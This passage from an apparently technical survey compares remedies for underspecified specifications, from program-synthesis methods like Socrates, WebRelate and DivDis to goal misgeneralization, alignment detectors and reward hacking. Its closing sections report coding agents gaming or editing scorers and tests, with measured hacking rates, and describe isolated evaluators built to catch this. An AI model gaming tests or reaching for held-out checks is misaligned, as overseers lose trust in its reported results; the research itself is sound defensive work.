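Giving the right output can also be hard work. In an example from Barnaby and colleagues, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. In the one photo she edits, she is the only person smiling, the only blonde and the person furthest left, so many programs fit the example. The most informative photo to ask her about next might show a crowd, which would take her a long time to label.

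Their system, Socrates, instead describes an imaginary photo in words. Alice is blonde and smiling but not leftmost. Person X is leftmost and smiling but not blonde. Person Y is blonde but neither smiling nor leftmost. Socrates asks which faces should stay clear, and each answer points to a different program:

| Program | Faces it leaves clear | Answer that selects it |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everyone except Alice | Alice | Only Alice |
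| Blur faces that are not smiling | Alice and X | Alice and X |
| Blur faces without blonde hair | Alice and Y | Alice and Y |
| Blur everyone except the leftmost person | X | None of the above |

To write such a question, Socrates works out the conditions under which pairs of programs disagree, then looks for a simple scene that separates as many pairs as possible. It groups the programs by what they would do in that scene and merges the groups into at most four answers. A language model puts the question into English. The ideal question maximizes

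1 − (programs in the largest group / all programs) − λ · complexity

where λ sets the penalty for questions that are hard to read. Without the penalty, the question about Alice scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, because any answer removes three of the four programs.

Socrates found the intended program in all 157 tasks, which covered tables, JSON, image editing and image search. The best rival tools found it in 76 to 86 percent of them. But the oracle never made a mistake, and the initial set of candidates always contained the intended program.

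Users sometimes answer incorrectly, and one wrong answer can eliminate the intended program. In one study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64.1 percent when they had to supply outputs. Socrates usually needed four or five questions per task. If errors were independent, a user would get four in a row right about 61 percent of the time with multiple choice and 17 percent of the time when supplying outputs.

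### Feedback on part of a program

A user who can read code may see what is wrong with a program before thinking of an input that exposes it. *Programming Not Only by Example* (Peleg, Shoham and Yahav, 2017) describes a developer who wants a program that finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring letters in a string. The developer gives one example, a long string for which the answer is "bd". The string also ends in "bd", so the synthesizer proposes "take the last two characters".

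A developer who can give only examples has to invent a string such as "cababc", where the answer is "ab". The system built by Peleg and colleagues also lets the developer ban an operation, require one, or fix how the program begins. It shows the value each step produces, so a developer can follow operations they have never used.

Examples cannot always rule out an unwanted operation, because they distinguish only programs that compute different functions. A program can contain the operation and still compute the right function. For instance, reversing a list twice leaves it unchanged, so no example can rule out an otherwise correct program that does this.

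In a study with 32 developers, commenting on part of a program was on average 2.14 times faster than giving an example. But it took more rounds, and the total time did not improve. According to the published counts, developers who used only examples reached a working program in 28 of 33 sessions. Those who could only comment on parts of the program succeeded in 18 of 27, and those who had both options in 24 of 32. Participants with both options still preferred commenting, choosing it about two thirds of the time, even though commenting alone had the lowest success rate.

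The method needs a program whose parts people can read and remove. A Python function written by a language model meets this condition, but the model's weights don't, because researchers can read only fragments of them. Telling the model to remove a special case from one function also doesn't stop it from writing a new special case in the next function.

### Using inputs without answers

Spreadsheets usually contain many rows for which the user has given no output. *WebRelate* (Inala and Singh, 2018) uses these rows to reject programs that produce impossible results. In one task, a user has a column of street addresses and wants the weather page for each. The example output for a Seattle address is a URL containing "Seattle+WA+98109", but the spreadsheet does not include ZIP codes. A program that treats 98109 as fixed text fits the example, but for an address in Cambridge, Massachusetts, it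 produces a URL with the Seattle ZIP code.

WebRelate runs a web search for each row and requires the program's output to be among the results. If O(x) is the list of possible outputs for an input x, the program P must satisfy

P(x) = y for every example (x, y), and P(x) ∈ O(x) for every other row x

WebRelate therefore learns to leave the ZIP code unspecified and choose the search result that matches the rest of the address. With this constraint, 85 percent of the 62 tasks that involved web addresses needed only one example, compared with 29 percent without it.

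The constraint only removes impossible outputs, so a wrong output can still pass. A rule that the output must be a member of the list would reject the program "fourth element" if one of the unlabelled lists had three entries, but would accept it if they all had five or more.

For many language model tasks, the possible outputs can't be narrowed to a list as short as a page of search results. Developers can still automatically reject some impossible answers, such as code that does not run. But in RLVR, this kind of check becomes part of the verifier, and a model can pass it with any answer that looks possible.

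### Where would the rivals come from?

A language model can write several programs for the same request. Barnaby and colleagues used a language-model agent to produce some of their candidate programs, so distinguishing inputs and multiple-choice questions already work on model-written programs. The user's answers select one of those programs but do not change the model's weights.

To choose between a network's possible behaviours, developers need several networks that earn the same reward in training but behave differently in other situations. Retraining with new random seeds may not produce such networks, because the retrained networks can all be biased toward the same simple, wrong rule.

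Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train for disagreement directly. Suppose every training photo shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A classifier could learn to recognize the animal or the background. Their method, DivDis, gives one network several output layers, called heads, and minimizes

(errors of every head on labelled photos) + λ · (mutual information between heads on unlabelled photos)

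Mutual information measures how well one head's answer predicts another's. Lee and colleagues minimize it rather than simply reward disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer would depend on the same feature. Another term penalizes heads for giving every unlabelled photo the same label. The method then picks the photos on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels them. For example, the label for a photo of a cow in the desert would show which head recognizes animals.

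"Diversify and Disambiguate" tests DivDis on bird photos where every waterbird in the labelled data appears over water and every landbird over land. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background.

| Method, with two heads or networks | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary networks, combined | 34.8% |
| Two ordinary networks, choosing the better one with labels | 36.0% |
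| DivDis | 82.4% |

Asking the user helped little when both networks had learned to rely on the background. Once the heads had learned different features, a few labels were enough, and DivDis with four labels beat two methods that fine-tuned a network on 128 labels.

DivDis needs unlabelled photos that show animals against unusual backgrounds, such as a cow in the desert. It also did less well on photos of celebrities, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0 percent. A rival method reached 81.1 percent when its developers could tune it on labelled groups.

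Some later work keeps the diverse copies but doesn't ask the user a question. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that adjust to new, unlabelled images by making their own predictions more confident. Five runs with different seeds ended with almost the same confidence, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9 to 45.1 percent. The paper's method adapts several copies at once, pushes them to differ and averages their predictions, which improved accuracy by 1 to 4 percent. In one setting, accuracy rose by 2.23 percent even without pushing the copies to differ. Averaging requires no user, but it cannot identify which copy has the right rule.

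### Asking a game-playing agent's overseer

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to an agent trained by reinforcement learning. CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent earns a reward for collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places.

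Their agent explored 50 of the new levels without reward and formed two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. It showed a person one image for each hypothesis, and the person chose the image that showed the real goal. The agent then practised on new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
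| Two hypotheses, pursues both | 65.4% |
| Two hypotheses, a person picks one | 71.7% |

The standard agent did little better than one that just kept moving right. It also did not get the extra practice, which may explain part of the improvement over it. The agent that pursued both goals got no answer from a person, so the answer itself seems to have added about six percentage points.

This is the closest match to a distinguishing input in a reward-trained agent, but it comes from a single game with only two plausible goals. The algorithm is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues were testing their own company's product. A coding agent could have learned any of many unintended goals, and many of those are hard to show in a picture.

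The method also assumes that the intended behaviour earns as much reward as its rivals. This holds when the signal is incomplete, as with a verifier that accepts both rules about trains and lists of trains. When the signal is wrong, the behaviours that earn the most reward may all be bad. If we trained ten CoastRunners boats to get the highest score and to differ in other ways, they might all circle the lagoon in different ways instead of finishing the race.

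### Searching for revealing situations

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests another approach, which needs no rival networks. It trains a mouse to find cheese in a maze, where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1 percent of training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 percent of the possible average reward, so ordinary training may not correct this mistake.

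The proposed remedy is an adversary that chooses training mazes with high *regret*:

regret = best possible reward in this maze − reward the agent gets

A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, so the adversary keeps selecting those mazes until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. The adversary works much like the oracle in counterexample-guided synthesis. The paper proves that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum must do nearly as well as possible on any mix of the available mazes.

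In two of the three test environments, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10 percent of the mazes distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1 percent was enough. The best adversary prevented this in all three environments even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the two goals, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible reward, which developers usually could not make for a realistic task. When the adversary had to estimate the best reward from past attempts, it did worse than standard training in the most complex environment.

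The search also works only if the reward is correct in the mazes it finds. If the reward were the boat's points, high regret would mean only that the boat could have earned more points by circling.

### Training against a check or keeping it apart

Developers can instead strengthen the check. They can generate more tests, hold some tests back, change details that should not affect the answer (as in the renaming test for trains), or have people audit a sample of accepted answers. They can use each method as part of the reward or only to measure the result.

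The earlier search for the largest number in a list illustrates the difference. Given [3,1,2] → 3 and [1,5] → 5, the synthesizer with tools for recursion returned "the larger of the first and last elements". A held-back test, [2,7,4] → 7, reveals the error. If the user then adds it to the examples, the synthesizer returns "the larger of the first two elements", which is also wrong but passes all three. The test can't reveal this second error because the search now returns only programs that pass it.

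The earlier bound for random examples was N(1 − ε)^m, where N is the number of candidate programs. With a billion programs to choose from, the synthesizer needed 482 examples to make an error rate of 5 percent or more unlikely. With held-out tests, the program is fixed before anyone runs them, so N is 1, and 77 tests give the same assurance, provided they resemble the inputs the program will receive later.

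*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* makes a similar argument about AI systems. It describes a developer with a list of training methods, 90 percent of which would produce a misaligned model, and a fairly good test for alignment. Suppose the test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. If the developer tries methods at random and keeps the first model that passes, that model has an even chance of being aligned, because a method is as likely to produce an aligned model that passes (0.1 × 0.9) as a misaligned one that passes (0.9 × 0.1). If the developer instead trains every model until it passes, the test no longer distinguishes aligned models from misaligned ones, and the chance could fall back to 10 percent.

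The post compares this to looking for a French speaker in the street. Asking passers-by to translate a phrase on the spot will probably find one, but a poster offering £1,000,000 for the translation will attract people who looked it up. The post also considers the objection that real tests will be worse and aligned models rarer. If 1 percent of models were aligned and they were twice as likely as the others to pass, a model that passed would still have only about a 2 percent chance of being aligned.

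Keeping a check out of training is therefore not always better than training on it. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that developers should train on some imperfect measures of alignment and hold others in reserve, because what they leave out of training determines what they can still measure. A reserved check can also become less reliable if developers keep revising their training method until the model passes, because they are then optimizing against the check themselves, only more slowly.

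The experiments described earlier show that training against a better check can work. Renaming the trains during training kept one model from learning to give lists, and audits kept a small model from learning to copy hints. With these checks, the known exploit no longer increased reward. Generated tests made much less difference in Zhang's experiment, where the model had not learned the wrong behavior from the original tests.

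### Keeping the check out of reach

A synthesizer cannot look at tests that its user holds back, but a coding agent might find them. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) therefore gives each agent a scorer in its workspace, which the agent can read and sometimes edit, and runs a separate evaluator in an isolated container. The evaluator recomputes the result on data that the agent cannot access.

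*BAITBENCH* similarly recomputes each agent's score on both public and held-out data. Two language models then use these scores, the code and a record of the agent's actions to judge whether an improvement was genuine. They found reward hacking in 20.8 to 76.1 percent of runs, depending on the agent. Adding a validation rule to the prompt cut GPT-5.4's rate from 62 to 38 percent, but the other six agents' rates changed by less than ten percentage points.

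Held-out tests are also an imperfect way to detect gaming. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming agents, found that some agents gamed the tests but still failed some of the visible ones, so a study that examined only passing programs would miss them. An honest program can also fail a held-out test if the visible tests didn't cover what it checks. *EvilGenie* suggests using held-out tests as a first filter that takes little compute, then having a language model read the suspicious cases.

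### Remedies compared

A dash in the table means that the assessment rests on the remedy's conditions, not on a test in that setting.

| Remedy | What it needs | Evidence in synthesis or program repair | Evidence with trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing inputs | Rivals that include the intended behaviour, and a user who can give the right output | 77.5% of 95 tasks solved, with error-free answers | Bird classifiers: 82.4% on the worst group, against 36.0% for ordinary networks |
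| Multiple-choice questions | The same, plus differences that people can understand | All 157 tasks solved with error-free answers; people answered 88.5% of questions correctly | One game: coin found in 71.7% of levels, against 59.1% |
| Feedback on parts of a program | A readable program | Faster rounds, but no gain in total time or correctness | – |
| Limits on possible outputs | A list of possible outputs for each new input | One example enough in 85% of tasks, against 29% | – |
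| Search for revealing situations | A correct reward in those situations | Reliable when a complete specification exists | Worked in most grid-world tests; failed when estimates of the best reward were poor |
| More tests in training | Tests that expose the unintended behaviour | Slightly better patches | Difference of 0.2 points in small code models |
| Renaming in training | Knowledge of which details should not matter | – | Prevented lists of trains in one training run |
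| Audits in training | Someone who can recognize a correct answer | – | Correct answers rose from 2.2% to 97.2% in a small, artificial task |
| Checks kept apart | A check that the model cannot reach and developers do not optimize against | Exposed errors in 74.1% of Java patches | Helped to identify reward hacking in 20.8% to 76.1% of runs, depending on the agent |
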